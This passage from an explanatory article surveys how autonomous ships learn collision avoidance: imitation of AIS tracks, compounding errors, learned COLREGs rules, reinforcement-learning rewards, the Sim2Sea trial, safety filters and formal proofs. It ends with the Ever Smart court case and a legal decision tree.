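3. They pair each situation with an action. The situation consists of the ship's own recent movement, the goal, and the recent movement of up to ten other vessels within one nautical mile. The action is the ship's change of position and heading over the next ten seconds.
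4. They train a neural network to generate actions like the recorded ones, four at a time.
5. They let the trained policy steer a ship in simulation, through traffic recorded in later months. The other ships repeat their recorded movements.

A study of collision avoidance alone would also extract encounters at step 2, for example by keeping pairs of ships whose predicted CPA fell below a limit.

The network at step 4 produces a varied set of plausible actions rather than the average one. If half the officers pass an anchored ship on one side and half on the other, the average of their actions is a course straight at it.

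The table shows the main imitation policy's results in four groups of anchorages, which Pham and colleagues label with codes. A collision means that two hulls' outlines overlap in the simulation, and clearance is the smallest gap between hulls during an episode. The last column shows the results with a safety check added.

| Anchorage group | Reached the goal | Collided | Median clearance, policy | Median clearance, recorded ships | Collided with safety check |
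|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 89.4% | 20.4% | 88 m | 120 m | 1.1% |
| AESPA | 93.1% | 45.1% | 8.5 m | 76 m | 3.4% |
| AEPBC | 89.8% | 27.8% | 56 m | 106 m | 1.9% |
| AWW | 77.7% | 25.4% | 80 m | 119 m | 2.3% |

The policy learned where ships go far better than it learned to keep clear of other ships. In the AESPA group, it reached its goal more often than in any other group but collided in almost half of the episodes. When Pham and colleagues instead used copies of a similar policy to control every qualifying ship in the strait's traffic lanes and junctions, the ships reached 91% to 97% of their goals and collided in 10% to 14% of cases.

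The safety check is a fixed, untrained procedure that projects the movement of nearby ships in straight lines for 160 seconds. If the policy's next actions would lead to an overlap, the check normally substitutes a slower speed or a turn that avoids it. This prevented more than nine tenths of the collisions. In the AEW group, it prevented 98% of those with anchored ships and 76% of those with moving ones. So most of what the policy had failed to learn was basic collision avoidance rather than subtle seamanship. However, the check stopped reducing collisions when the researchers added random errors of 10 metres or more to the positions it received.

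Copying a track closely is also weak evidence of good navigation. One forecasting model, which predicted the whole track at the start and then followed it without adjusting, had the lowest tracking error in the AEW group but reached only 53% of its goals.

None of this tests the judgement needed in the six-mile crossing. The policy receives no information about a ship more than a mile away, so the other vessel in that crossing would first appear about three minutes before the CPA. Pham and colleagues also say that reaching the goal does not show compliance with the regulations.

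### Predicting the other ship

A more modest use of the records is to predict where other ships will go and leave the choice of action to something else. *Proactive Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* (Murray and Perera, 2021) treats historical AIS data as an artificial form of experience. It starts from a theory of how people gain experience, in which officers who know an area have sorted its traffic into familiar patterns. They can then recognise which pattern a new ship fits and expect the ship to follow it.

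Their method copies this in three stages. First, a program groups past tracks in an area, such as the waters around Tromsø in northern Norway, into typical routes. A second program assigns a ship under way to one of those routes, using its recent movement and details such as its type and length. A third, trained only on tracks from that route, predicts the ship's position up to 30 minutes ahead.

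They chose 30 minutes so that the autonomous ship could act before the COLREGs assign any roles. They cite a standard guide to the rules, which suggests that ships in the open sea are free to manoeuvre until they are about 5 to 8 miles apart. At 15 knots, a ship covers that distance in 20 to 32 minutes. If an autonomous ship could foresee an encounter earlier than this, a slight change of speed might prevent it without anyone having to decide what counts as "substantial" action.

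Murray and Perera report that the mean error of the 30-minute prediction in a companion study was about 500 metres. Sorting the tracks into groups had cut the error by 64% compared with one model trained on all of them. A 500-metre error is small enough to warn of a likely meeting, but it is half the CPA in the six-mile crossing, so it would often be unclear which ship would pass ahead. The mean also gives little indication of the error for an unusual ship. A program trained on earlier crossings might have warned the pilot of the *Adarte* that a ferry sometimes turned to run down outside the lanes, but only if it had given some weight to the less common route.

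Acting very early also has a drawback. Porathe points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019) that a machine might foresee a close encounter several hours before a human navigator would. If it manoeuvred then, its actions might make no sense to the officers on nearby ships.

### Measuring what "early" means

For encounters in which the COLREGs do apply, Porathe suggests using local AIS data to work out what "early" and "substantial" mean. The first step would be to find the zone around a ship that navigators tend to keep other ships out of, which is usually larger in the open sea than in narrow waters. The next would be to look for a larger zone, outside which an action counts as early.

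In an invented example, a researcher extracts 1,000 crossings from one strait and finds that half of the give-way ships had begun to turn by a range of 4 miles, and nine tenths by 2.5 miles. The programmer could then require the autonomous ship to turn before the range falls to 4 miles. This is much better than guessing, and it addresses the worry that autonomous ships trained only with each other would learn to turn at a distance that surprises everyone else.

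Porathe stresses, though, that the number depends on the traffic at the time as well as the place, and that local habits can contradict the rules. An officer on the *Stena Carisma*, a ferry that crossed between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at more than 30 knots, told him that the crew kept out of the way of everything that moved because the ship was so fast and manoeuvrable. Including that ferry's tracks in the training data for a slow tanker would teach the tanker's navigation system the wrong habits.

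Extracting crossings from the records can also leave out the best officers. The researcher has to define a crossing, perhaps as two ships 6 miles apart that are predicted to pass within a mile of each other. An officer who altered course at 10 miles doesn't appear in that sample, because by 6 miles the ships were no longer predicted to pass that close. Murray and Perera think that experienced navigators probably do act this far ahead. If they are right, the sample would make "early" look later than it is in good practice.

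### Rare encounters and lucky escapes

Ships hold their course most of the time. In a 100-minute passage, recorded as 600 ten-second steps, the officer might make one avoiding turn that lasts two minutes. A policy that always carries straight on would agree with the officer in 588 of the 600 steps, or 98%, but fail in the only encounter. Researchers can give encounters more weight in training, but this doesn't add new ones. Cases where an officer rightly departed from a rule must be much rarer still, and each records one officer's choice without showing what would have happened if the officer had followed the rule.

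The records also contain bad decisions that happened to end well. In the six-mile crossing, holding course would have been harmless only because the other ship was not two knots faster. A policy that copies the track can learn to hold course even when the other ship's speed makes that dangerous.

Selecting only the encounters that ended well doesn't solve this. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) mentions a neural network that learned collision avoidance from data on successful encounters. This selection removes the collisions but keeps the narrow escapes, including the minimal turns that Hirst considers bad practice. A researcher could discard every pass closer than a mile, but would then be deciding what distance is safe, which the data were supposed to show. It is also unclear whether even officers' usual practice is a good enough standard.

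### How small errors grow

A policy trained on recorded voyages has been trained only on situations that officers got into. When it steers the ship itself, a small mistake leads to a situation slightly different from those in the records, where another mistake is more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift. It is a form of distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) lists several possible causes of the first mistake, including too few demonstrations and a policy that cannot observe everything relevant. It describes the growth of errors as "unavoidable in general".

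Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let *T* be the number of steps in a voyage, and let *ε* be the average chance per step that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in situations the expert got into. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for ten seconds spent in danger. The policy's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

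*T*² × *ε*

For a voyage of 600 steps and an *ε* of 0.0001 (one departure in 10,000 steps), the limit is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would be 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06.

The gap between these numbers comes from mistakes that the policy never recovers from. Over the whole voyage, the chances of a mistake add up to 0.06. In the worst case, all of that chance falls on the first step, and a ship that goes wrong there stays in danger for all 600 steps. The expected time in danger is then 0.06 × 600 = 36 steps. With ten-second steps, this is an average of six minutes per voyage, against about half a second if errors did not compound. If the same chance were spread evenly over the voyage, the expected time in danger would be roughly 18 steps.

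This is a limit rather than a forecast, since a ship that has drifted 50 metres off its track in open water can usually steer back. There is much less room among anchored ships, so compounding errors may explain part of the collision rates that Pham and colleagues found. Their results don't isolate this cause, because the policy also lacked information that the officers had, and the ships around it could not react.

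Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from the records and then steers in a simulator. An expert reviews the situations it got into and states the right action for each. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The policy therefore learns to recover from the mistakes it tends to make.

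The gain depends on whether the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If the expert could correct any single wrong action within *u* steps, the limit would become *u* × *T* × *ε*, with *ε* now measured in the situations that the policy itself gets into. If *u* is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit falls from 36 to 0.3. But if the policy has turned across the bow of a tanker at close range, recovery may be impossible, and *u* is large.

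DAgger also needs an expert to say what the ship should do in the situations the learner reaches, and an AIS archive can't provide those answers. Experienced officers would have to work through a great many situations in a simulator. They would need to watch each one develop, since a single image of the traffic doesn't show whether the other ship has held its course for the last ten minutes.

### Learning a rule that people can read

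Nobody can check what a neural network has learned about Rule 15 by looking at the numbers inside it. Inductive logic programming avoids this problem. It takes positive and negative examples and some background knowledge, and searches for a short logical rule that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

Treloar, Varghese and colleagues, in *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, applied the method to the COLREGs in 2025. They divided the horizon around a ship into 32 numbered sectors of 11.25 degrees each, and first tried to recover Rule 13, on overtaking, by giving the program five examples. In two of them, another ship was overtaking from sector 12 or 22. In two more, the other ship was in sector 9 or 23, just outside the overtaking arc. In the last, it was in sector 12 but there was no risk of collision.

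The program learned to apply Rule 13 when there is a risk of collision and the ship is in sectors 12 to 22. The researchers' handwritten version covers sectors 10 to 22. The program had no examples from sectors 10 or 11, so its rule starts at sector 12, the nearest sector for which it had one.

This small error could reverse the duties of the two ships. Suppose a fast ship comes up on a slower one from 120 degrees off the slower ship's starboard bow, which is in sector 11. Under Rule 13, the fast ship is overtaking and must keep clear. Under the learned rule, the encounter counts as a crossing, so the slower ship would have to give way because the other is on its starboard side. But the mistake is easy to find, because anyone who knows the regulations can read the learned rule and correct the number.

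The second experiment concerned an exception to Rule 15, on crossing. Treloar and colleagues based it on the collision between the *Thomaseverett* and the *Esso Chittagong*. By their account, the *Esso Chittagong* was in a narrow channel and constrained by its draught (too deep in the water to leave its course safely), and the courts found that the *Thomaseverett* had violated Rule 18. In two of the program's three examples, own ship was constrained by its draught and had another vessel on its starboard bow. In the third, it was unconstrained. The program learned that a ship that would normally give way in a crossing should stand on if it is constrained by its draught.

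The current COLREGs make that conclusion doubtful. Rule 18 requires most other vessels to avoid impeding a ship constrained by its draught, if circumstances allow. But under Rule 8, that ship must still follow the steering rules once a risk of collision exists. A ship that followed the learned exception might hold its course when it was required to turn. The program fitted its examples correctly, so the error came from how the researchers had labelled them.

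The two experiments used eight examples in total. Each example contained two ships at a single moment, with the risk of collision supplied as a fact. Rule 13 is also the only rule here that already contains a number. Treloar and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they leave distances, changes over time, uncertain sensor data, encounters among several ships and the choice of action for later. They note that the 1972 conference rejected a proposal to define risk of collision by CPA alone, so the risk they supplied as a fact would itself be hard to compute.

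They plan to collect further examples from human supervisors who override the system in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. Like DAgger, this would produce examples where the current rules fail. Someone would still have to translate each override into terms the program can use, such as "constrained by draught". If the supervisor acted on something that has no such term, the program could not learn it.

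## What can a machine learn by trial and error in simulation?

A simulator can supply dangerous encounters, which are rare in recorded voyages, and show how different actions would have turned out. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) found 49 critical encounters in a month of AIS data from three large areas off the US coast, but generated 2,000 artificial ones in minutes. A policy can go through these encounters repeatedly and try a different action after a collision.

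### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the simulator advances in short steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the ships' new positions and the policy's reward or penalty.

In Krasowski and Althoff's simulator, each step lasts ten seconds. The observation consists of 27 numbers, including the ship's own speed and heading, the distance to the goal, and the distance, direction and closing speed of one vessel within 8 kilometres in each of four sectors. This is enough for their two-ship encounters, but in a fleet of twenty trawlers it would cover at most four. Each action combines one of seven rates of turn with one of seven accelerations. A run ends when the ship reaches its goal, collides, stops, leaves the area or runs out of time.

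A more detailed observation can make learning harder. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Meyer, Heiberg and colleagues first gave their policy every reading from a ring of distance sensors, and training stalled. Using far fewer sensors didn't work either. Instead, they grouped the readings into sectors and told the policy how far the vessel could go in each sector before the gaps between obstacles became too narrow for it.

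At first the policy acts almost at random. After a batch of runs, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the policy usually earns from that situation. Actions that did better than usual become more likely, and the others less likely. Both teams used proximal policy optimization, which limits how far one update can change the policy. If the policy turns to starboard with a probability of 10% and the limit is one fifth, raising the probability beyond 12% in a single update has no further benefit. This prevents a few lucky runs from changing the policy too much. Krasowski and Althoff trained each policy for three million steps, equivalent to almost a year of continuous sailing.

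### Two weights and one crossing

The six-mile crossing shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose a designer scores the first 24 minutes as follows:

score = miles made good to the north − 0.01 × degrees turned − 1 if own ship crosses ahead − *a* × miles by which the CPA falls short of 2 − *b* × minutes before the turn − 100 if the ships collide

The first term rewards progress and the second discourages needless control effort. The next three are penalties based on the rules about crossing ahead, passing at a safe distance and acting early. The 2 miles comes from the Nautical Institute's guideline, but the designer still has to choose *a* and *b*. The table uses the same simplifying assumptions as before, and own ship stays on its new course. The best score in each column is in bold.

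| Manoeuvre | CPA (miles) | Progress (miles) | Score, *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | Score, *a* = 3, *b* = 0 | Score, *a* = 3, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.54 | 4.8 | 2.3 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 30° at once | 1.25 | 4.2 | **3.1** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60° at once | 2.87 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | **1.8** |
| 60° after 6 minutes | 2.00 | 3.0 | 2.4 | **2.4** | 1.2 |
| 60° after 12 minutes | 1.13 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −2.0 |

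With the first pair of weights, the policy should learn to make a modest turn that leaves 1.25 miles between the ships. If the designer triples the penalty for passing close, the policy should learn to wait six minutes and then turn 60 degrees. If the designer also penalises waiting, it should learn to turn 60 degrees at once. Only the weights have changed, so the designer can't use the simulator to determine which of these policies has learned good seamanship.

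The list of permitted actions also limits what a policy can learn. With an immediate 45-degree turn, the ship would pass 2.1 miles from the other ship and score 2.9 with either of the last two pairs of weights, more than with any manoeuvre in those columns. A policy that could choose only turns of 30, 60 or 90 degrees could not learn to make that turn.

Published reward functions involve similar choices. Krasowski and Althoff give 50 points for reaching the goal and deduct 50 for a collision and 40 for stopping. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a ship that stops to avoid a collision therefore loses only 10 points fewer than one that collides. Their reason was practical, since stopping ends the run and lets the policy start again in a situation it can learn more from. The penalty may do no harm in open water, but in the narrow strait described earlier, slowing right down might be the best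 thing to do.

In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) use one number, *λ*, to balance following the planned path against avoiding obstacles. Raising *λ* makes the ship keep closer to its path and do less to avoid nearby obstacles.

Penalising a policy for breaking the rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, because it may still score higher overall by breaking one. In Krasowski and Althoff's tests, adding such a penalty reduced the average number of violations per run only from 2.65 to 2.24. Results can look much better in simpler tests. In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues ran 100 slightly varied episodes each of a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port, and their policy behaved correctly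 in all of them. They caution that nothing guarantees the same behaviour in more complex encounters.

### What the simulator leaves out

The ship in Krasowski and Althoff's simulator always moves where its bow points, and no wind, wave or current pushes it. A real ship slides sideways and loses speed as it turns, and it takes time to respond to the rudder. Vaaler and colleagues use a fuller model of a 1:70 replica of a supply ship, which can drift sideways and is pushed by random forces and by currents of up to about a fifth of its top speed.

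Sensors are harder to simulate well. Wang and Zhao (2024) point out in *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that unwanted echoes from waves, buoys and land can obscure a vessel on radar. A simulator can add random errors to every position, but this doesn't reproduce a yacht that fails to appear at all or a ship whose AIS reports the wrong status. The policy will learn to deal with such faults only if someone thinks to include them in the simulation.

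The simulator's assumptions about how other ships behave probably matter most. In the six-mile crossing, if own ship turns 30 degrees at once and the other ship holds its course, the closest point of approach (CPA) is 1.25 miles. If own ship were going 10% faster than the simulator assumed, the CPA would be 1.09 miles, which is still tolerable. But if the other ship turned 30 degrees to port at the same moment, the CPA would be 0.15 miles, or about 270 metres. Under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel should avoid such a turn if it can, but officers sometimes turn the wrong way.

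Engineers can also measure how their own ship responds to the rudder and correct the model, but they have no equivalent measurement for the officers on other ships, whose actions depend on what they think the engineers' ship is about to do.

### Traffic for training

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that no standard simulation of interacting ships exists. Researchers commonly use traffic that never reacts, with ships that sail straight ahead or repeat recorded tracks. This traffic takes little computation and is easy to reproduce, but a stand-on vessel that holds its course will often collide if the other ship never gives way. A policy trained in this traffic may therefore learn to manoeuvre whenever it meets another ship, even when Rule 17 requires it to hold its course.

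Recorded tracks make the traffic look more realistic, but the recorded ships cannot react to the policy being tested. For their tests on recorded encounters, Krasowski and Althoff removed one of the two ships and let the policy steer in its place. The other ship repeats what its officer did at the time, which may have been a response to the removed ship. If that officer gave way, the recorded ship will also give way in the test, however badly the policy steers.

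Researchers can make the traffic respond by training several ships together. In Wang and Zhao's simulation, the ships share one reward and send each other short messages. During training, part of the program can see what every ship observes and does, but afterwards each ship acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives. The messages have no preset meanings, but the ships develop a consistent code and coordinate much better than ships trained with single-agent methods. An officer on a crewed ship wouldn't know that code, though. The ships may also settle on manoeuvres that only ships trained with them would expect, as the simulated drivers did when they learned to keep left.

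Krasowski and colleagues wrote a model of a competent ship instead. Their Intelligent Sailing Model detects which rule applies, plots a course that complies with it, and steers a ship of a given type along that course. They tested the model in 4,049 critical scenarios, some of which included recorded or specially constructed tracks. When every ship in the traffic used the model, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. Because the course depends on readable settings, a researcher can see why a simulated ship turned.

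However, this is a model of people who follow the rules. It covers only power-driven ships on the open sea, and the researchers left out the rule on last-minute manoeuvres because it isn't needed if everyone obeys the others. Training in this traffic would never expose a policy to anyone like the pilot of the *Adarte*. Traffic that imitates recorded voyages might include more human habits, but the imitated ships that Pham and colleagues simulated in the Singapore Strait collided far too often to be realistic. For now, a mixture of all these kinds of traffic, including some ships that ignore the rules and some encounters in which earlier policies failed, would probably prepare a policy better than any one kind.

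### Sim2Sea's trial at sea

Few learned policies have steered a full-sized vessel. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, then used it to control a 17-ton unmanned vessel without further training. They believe this is the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size.

They trained on two maps, each 2 kilometres square. One has a coastline and fish-farming areas that the vessel must not enter, and the other has a port with a narrow opening in its breakwater. Each map contains three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which the simulator treats as circles. The moving obstacles start in random places, follow random routes at constant speed, and never react to the vessel.

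The policy receives simulated chart, satellite positioning, AIS and radar data, and it chooses one of 18 headings, about 20 degrees apart. It earns points for getting closer to the goal and a large bonus for reaching it. It receives a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the permitted area, a small penalty for each step, and a penalty for going too near an obstacle. The reward, as Cui and colleagues describe it, has no term for obeying the COLREGs.

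They took three main steps to make the policy safer and to narrow the gap between simulation and sea. The policy receives a short history of observations as well as the latest one, so that it can work out how the vessel is drifting and how slowly it responds. A separate calculation removes any heading that would lead to a collision within a few steps. They also used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator so that the policy can't rely on its exact details. They added small random errors to the observations and commands, and gave each run a different current:

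current = *A* × *f*(*t*) × main direction + *ε* × random direction

The strength *A* and the main direction vary from run to run. The factor *f*(*t*) fluctuates between 0.8 and 1 during a run, and *ε* adds a small disturbance.

The policy succeeded in 93% of runs on the coastline map and 90% on the port map. The best alternative, a policy whose reward did include the COLREGs, succeeded in 83% and 77%. Cui and colleagues say they tested ten runs per scenario and trained three copies of each learned method. The percentages fit 30 runs per figure, which would mean 28 and 27 successes for the first policy. With so few runs, its lead of three successes on the coastline map and four on the port map could easily be chance.

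For the sea trials, the vessel travelled at a fixed speed of 10 knots, although it can reach 32. The policy chose a heading once a second, and a conventional controller worked the engines and steering. An operator stayed on board, ready to take over. The trials took place on open water, with coastlines and fixed obstacles simulated by computer. The system added real vessels when it detected them by AIS.

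Cui and colleagues report that the policy reached its goals smoothly and without collisions. They also tested two reduced versions on the water. One had trained without domain randomisation, and its track oscillated under real disturbances. The other had no history of observations, and it manoeuvred erratically and collided, presumably with obstacles that existed only on the map. The researchers don't give the number of runs, the location, or any figures for encounters with real vessels.

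The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a real hull in real currents, which wasn't obvious beforehand. The comparison with the reduced versions gives some evidence about which parts of the training helped. However, the trial can't give a useful estimate of how often the policy would fail. Even ten runs without a collision wouldn't rule out a high collision rate, because a policy that collides in a quarter of its runs would have about a 6% chance of completing ten without one.

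The trial also provides little evidence about judgement in traffic. At 10 knots, a vessel crosses the map in about six and a half minutes, far less time than the six-mile crossing takes to develop. A 17-ton vessel can turn and stop far more quickly than a cargo ship, so it has less need to act early. The reported results do not show how an officer on another ship would have interpreted its manoeuvres.

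### Checks that can overrule the policy

The calculation that removes headings in Sim2Sea, like the safety check that Pham and colleagues added to their policy, is a simple way to overrule dangerous choices. A predictive safety filter looks further ahead, and Vaaler and colleagues built one for ships. At every step it solves this problem:

minimise the difference between the proposed action and the permitted action, subject to every predicted position being at least a safe distance from all obstacles

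The prediction covers 25 seconds, which on the usual scaling corresponds to about three and a half minutes for the full-sized ship. It must also end in a state from which the vessel could stay safe. If the proposed action passes, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that gives a safe prediction.

The filter greatly reduced collisions. In early training, an unfiltered policy crashed in around 40% of runs among fixed obstacles, while the filtered one never crashed. Vaaler and colleagues then tested both on maps of the Trondheim fjord with ships from AIS records. On the easiest route, the unfiltered policy collided in 17% of runs and the filtered one in none. In 300 runs over three routes, the filtered policy collided three times.

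One of those collisions happened because the filter assumes that other ships will keep their present course and speed. A ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance when it turned to starboard, as the real ship had done, and came towards the vessel. By then they were too close for the filter to find a way to avoid a collision. Vaaler and colleagues had also made the safe distance a strong preference instead of an absolute limit, so that the calculation would always produce an answer. The filter can therefore return an action even when no safe one exists.

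A filter that prevents every crash can also keep a policy from learning caution, because the policy never receives the collision penalty. One policy trained with the filter, and with no other penalty for coming close to obstacles, avoided collisions in only 23% of runs after the researchers switched the filter off. When they deducted points for each correction the filter made, this rose to 94%. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) describes a similar combination of a filter and a penalty for safety violations.

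### What Krasowski and Althoff proved

Krasowski and Althoff go further and guarantee that a learned policy will obey certain rules. They first rewrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. With the settings they chose, the rule for a crossing ship that must give way reads roughly as follows:

always: if the crossing encounter lasts, then own ship turns at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds, and at some point between 60 and 200 seconds the ships are no longer on a collision course

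They wrote similar rules for head-on and overtaking encounters, a rule that forbids a stand-on vessel to turn, and an emergency rule that takes priority over the others. A program tracks which of these situations own ship is in. If own ship must give way, the program simulates each possible turn in 40-second segments, for up to 200 seconds. It keeps only the turns that lead to a manoeuvre that satisfies the rule without a collision, and the policy must choose from these.

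Their first theorem states that the program's set of situations correctly represents the formal rules. Their second states that a policy restricted to the remaining actions will comply with those rules. The proofs rest on five assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no obstacles or traffic lanes.
- There is one other vessel, and both are power-driven.
- Own ship moves exactly as the model predicts.
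- The system knows the other vessel's position, course and speed without error.
- No collision-avoidance rule applies at the start.

The program also assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed when own ship gives way, and will give way when own ship stands on. Only the emergency check does not use these assumptions. It calculates everywhere the other ship could be over the next three minutes, given limits on that ship's speed and acceleration. If own ship's present course would take it into that area, an emergency controller takes over and, depending on the situation, steers behind the other ship, turns 90 degrees or accelerates.

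The table shows results from the artificial encounters that Krasowski and Althoff had kept for testing, averaged over ten policies of each type.

| Rule penalty in the reward | Check on actions | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Yes | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Yes | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Yes | Active during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

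The check works best if the policy trains with it. Adding it after training nearly halved the share of goals reached, probably because the check led the policy into situations that were rare in training, another case of distribution shift. In the 49 recorded encounters, policies trained with the check also had no collisions or violations, and they reached 78.2% of their goals.

The proof covers the zeros for rule violations in the last two columns, but the zeros for collisions are only test results. Krasowski and Althoff could not verify the emergency manoeuvre because the COLREGs don't specify what minimising the risk of collision means. They also tuned the settings by hand so that all the rules could be satisfied, and left for later work a proof that this is always possible.

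The assumption of perfect measurement may be the easiest to relax. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses no learning and allows for errors in the other ship's position and velocity up to a stated limit. It rules out every velocity that could lead to a collision within those limits and keeps the ship out of shallow water. So far it has been tested only in simulation.

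The limit is hard to choose. To cover the 30-degree turn to port in the six-mile crossing, the planner would have to allow for an error of about 5 knots in the other ship's velocity, which is half that ship's speed. With that much allowance for every ship in a busy strait, it might find no safe velocity. In that case Patil and colleagues' planner slows the ship to a stop, which takes time and may put it in the way of the ship behind.

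Better engineering alone would not remove the assumption of only two vessels. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs don't resolve the conflicting duties a third ship can create, and without an agreed rule, there is nothing to prove compliance with. Proofs also can't cover fog, fishing vessels or narrow channels until someone formalises the rules for them.

Even with two ships in open water, a policy can comply with the formal rules and still show poor judgement. Suppose the other ship in the six-mile crossing were making 12 knots, which would put the two on a collision course. Because the check looks only seven minutes ahead for a possible collision, the formal rule would not require own ship to act until they were about 2 miles apart. By then it would be too late to pass 2 miles clear. The policy may act earlier, and the reward may encourage it to, but the proof doesn't require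 it.

A strict check could also block good judgement. Rule 2 may require a ship to depart from the other collision regulations, but Krasowski and Althoff's system allows this only through its fixed emergency manoeuvres. An experienced officer might turn to port because a third ship leaves no room to starboard. A check that permits only starboard turns would reject that action, even if the policy had learned it.

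## Who decides whether a manoeuvre showed good judgement?

Nobody can mark a policy's manoeuvre right or wrong without knowing what a competent officer would have done, or at least would have accepted. An examiner who applies the rules literally might fail an officer for turning to port when there is no room to starboard, while an experienced captain might praise her.

The most obvious standard for judging a manoeuvre is the text of the COLREGs. It assigns roles fairly well, and researchers have rewritten some of the rules as formulas that a computer can check. It helps much less with deciding what counts as "early" or "safe". Even the roles can be unclear, since programmers who set different limits for what counts as head-on get opposite duties from the same encounter. The other possible standards are court rulings, the judgement of expert panels, and what most ships do.

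### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving the port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, through a dredged channel. The *Alexandra 1*, a very large oil tanker, was waiting for a pilot just outside. The ships collided, causing more than $9.3 million of damage to the tanker and more than $2.5 million to the container ship, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021).

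The crews could have seen each other's ships for about 23 minutes before the collision. The UK Supreme Court notes that the ships approached each other on a steady bearing throughout that time, which is the classic sign of a collision course. The *Alexandra 1* was moving slowly towards the channel on a varying course. When the ships collided, it was making 2.4 knots and the *Ever Smart* was making 12.4.

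The *Ever Smart* was on the tanker's starboard side, so if the crossing rules applied, the tanker had to give way. But the *Ever Smart* was also in a narrow channel, where Rule 9 required it to keep to the channel's starboard side. The *Ever Smart*'s owners argued that the crossing rules applied, and the tanker's owners argued that they didn't.

The High Court agreed with the tanker's owners for two reasons, according to Lloyd's List. The court held that the narrow-channel rules displaced the crossing rules when one ship was in the channel and the other was preparing to enter it. It also held that the crossing rules would not have applied anyway, because the tanker had not been on a steady course. The judge put 80% of the liability on the *Ever Smart*. The Court of Appeal agreed with him on every point, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the appeal in 2021.

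It held that the crossing rules give way only where there is "a compelling necessity", in the words quoted by Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Supreme Court overturns earlier judgments on the Ever Smart*. Quadrant Chambers, a group of barristers, describes how the court sorted ships that approach a channel while another ship is coming out:

| What the approaching ship is doing | Do the crossing rules apply? |
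|---|---|
| Passing the entrance without intending to enter | Yes |
| Entering, and already adjusting its course and speed on its final approach | No |
| Intending to enter, but still waiting | Yes |

The *Alexandra 1* was still waiting, so it should have given way.

Suppose a developer had turned this collision into a test case in 2020 and asked a maritime lawyer for the correct answer. Relying on the decisions of two courts, the lawyer would have said that the crossing rules did not require the waiting ship to give way. From February 2021, that answer would have been wrong. The correct answer also depends on whether the approaching ship has begun its final approach, which a radar track may not show when the ship is moving slowly towards the entrance on a varying course.

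The ruling on steady courses affects how a program recognises an encounter. A program that treated the ships as crossing only once both had settled on a course might have waited the whole 23 minutes.

The case then went back to the original judge, who sat with two experienced mariners as advisers and gave judgment almost seven years after the collision (Admiralty Court, *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, 2022). According to EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, the tanker had failed to give way, but the *Ever Smart* could have avoided the consequences if its crew had kept a look-out, as the pilot had warned them to. The new split was 70:30, still in the tanker's favour. So even the final ruling divides the blame between two crews that both did badly, and a tester can't learn from it what a good officer on either bridge should have done at each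 minute.

Courts are probably the most authoritative source of answers about whether a manoeuvre showed good judgement, but they provide few. *The Application of the Collision Regulations* (Jackson, 2022) predicts that the judgment it discusses will become the leading authority on interpreting the COLREGs, and notes that such cases rarely reach the appeal courts. Courts also mostly see encounters that went wrong, and an officer who avoids a collision through excellent judgement creates no precedent.

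### Turning precedents into a decision tree

Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, try to turn rulings like this one into a key that a program can apply. They work at the universities of Surrey and Bath, and their decision tree supplies background knowledge for the rule-learning program that Treloar and colleagues tested on overtaking and crossing. The tree deals with these questions in a fixed order:

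1. Is there immediate danger? If so, Rule 2 allows any proportionate action.
2. Does either vessel have a special status, for example because it is fishing?
3. Is visibility restricted?
4. Is either ship in a narrow channel or a traffic lane?
5. Are the ships overtaking, meeting head-on or crossing?
6. If two duties still conflict, which one prevails? Usually it is the more specific one, unless a court has ruled otherwise.

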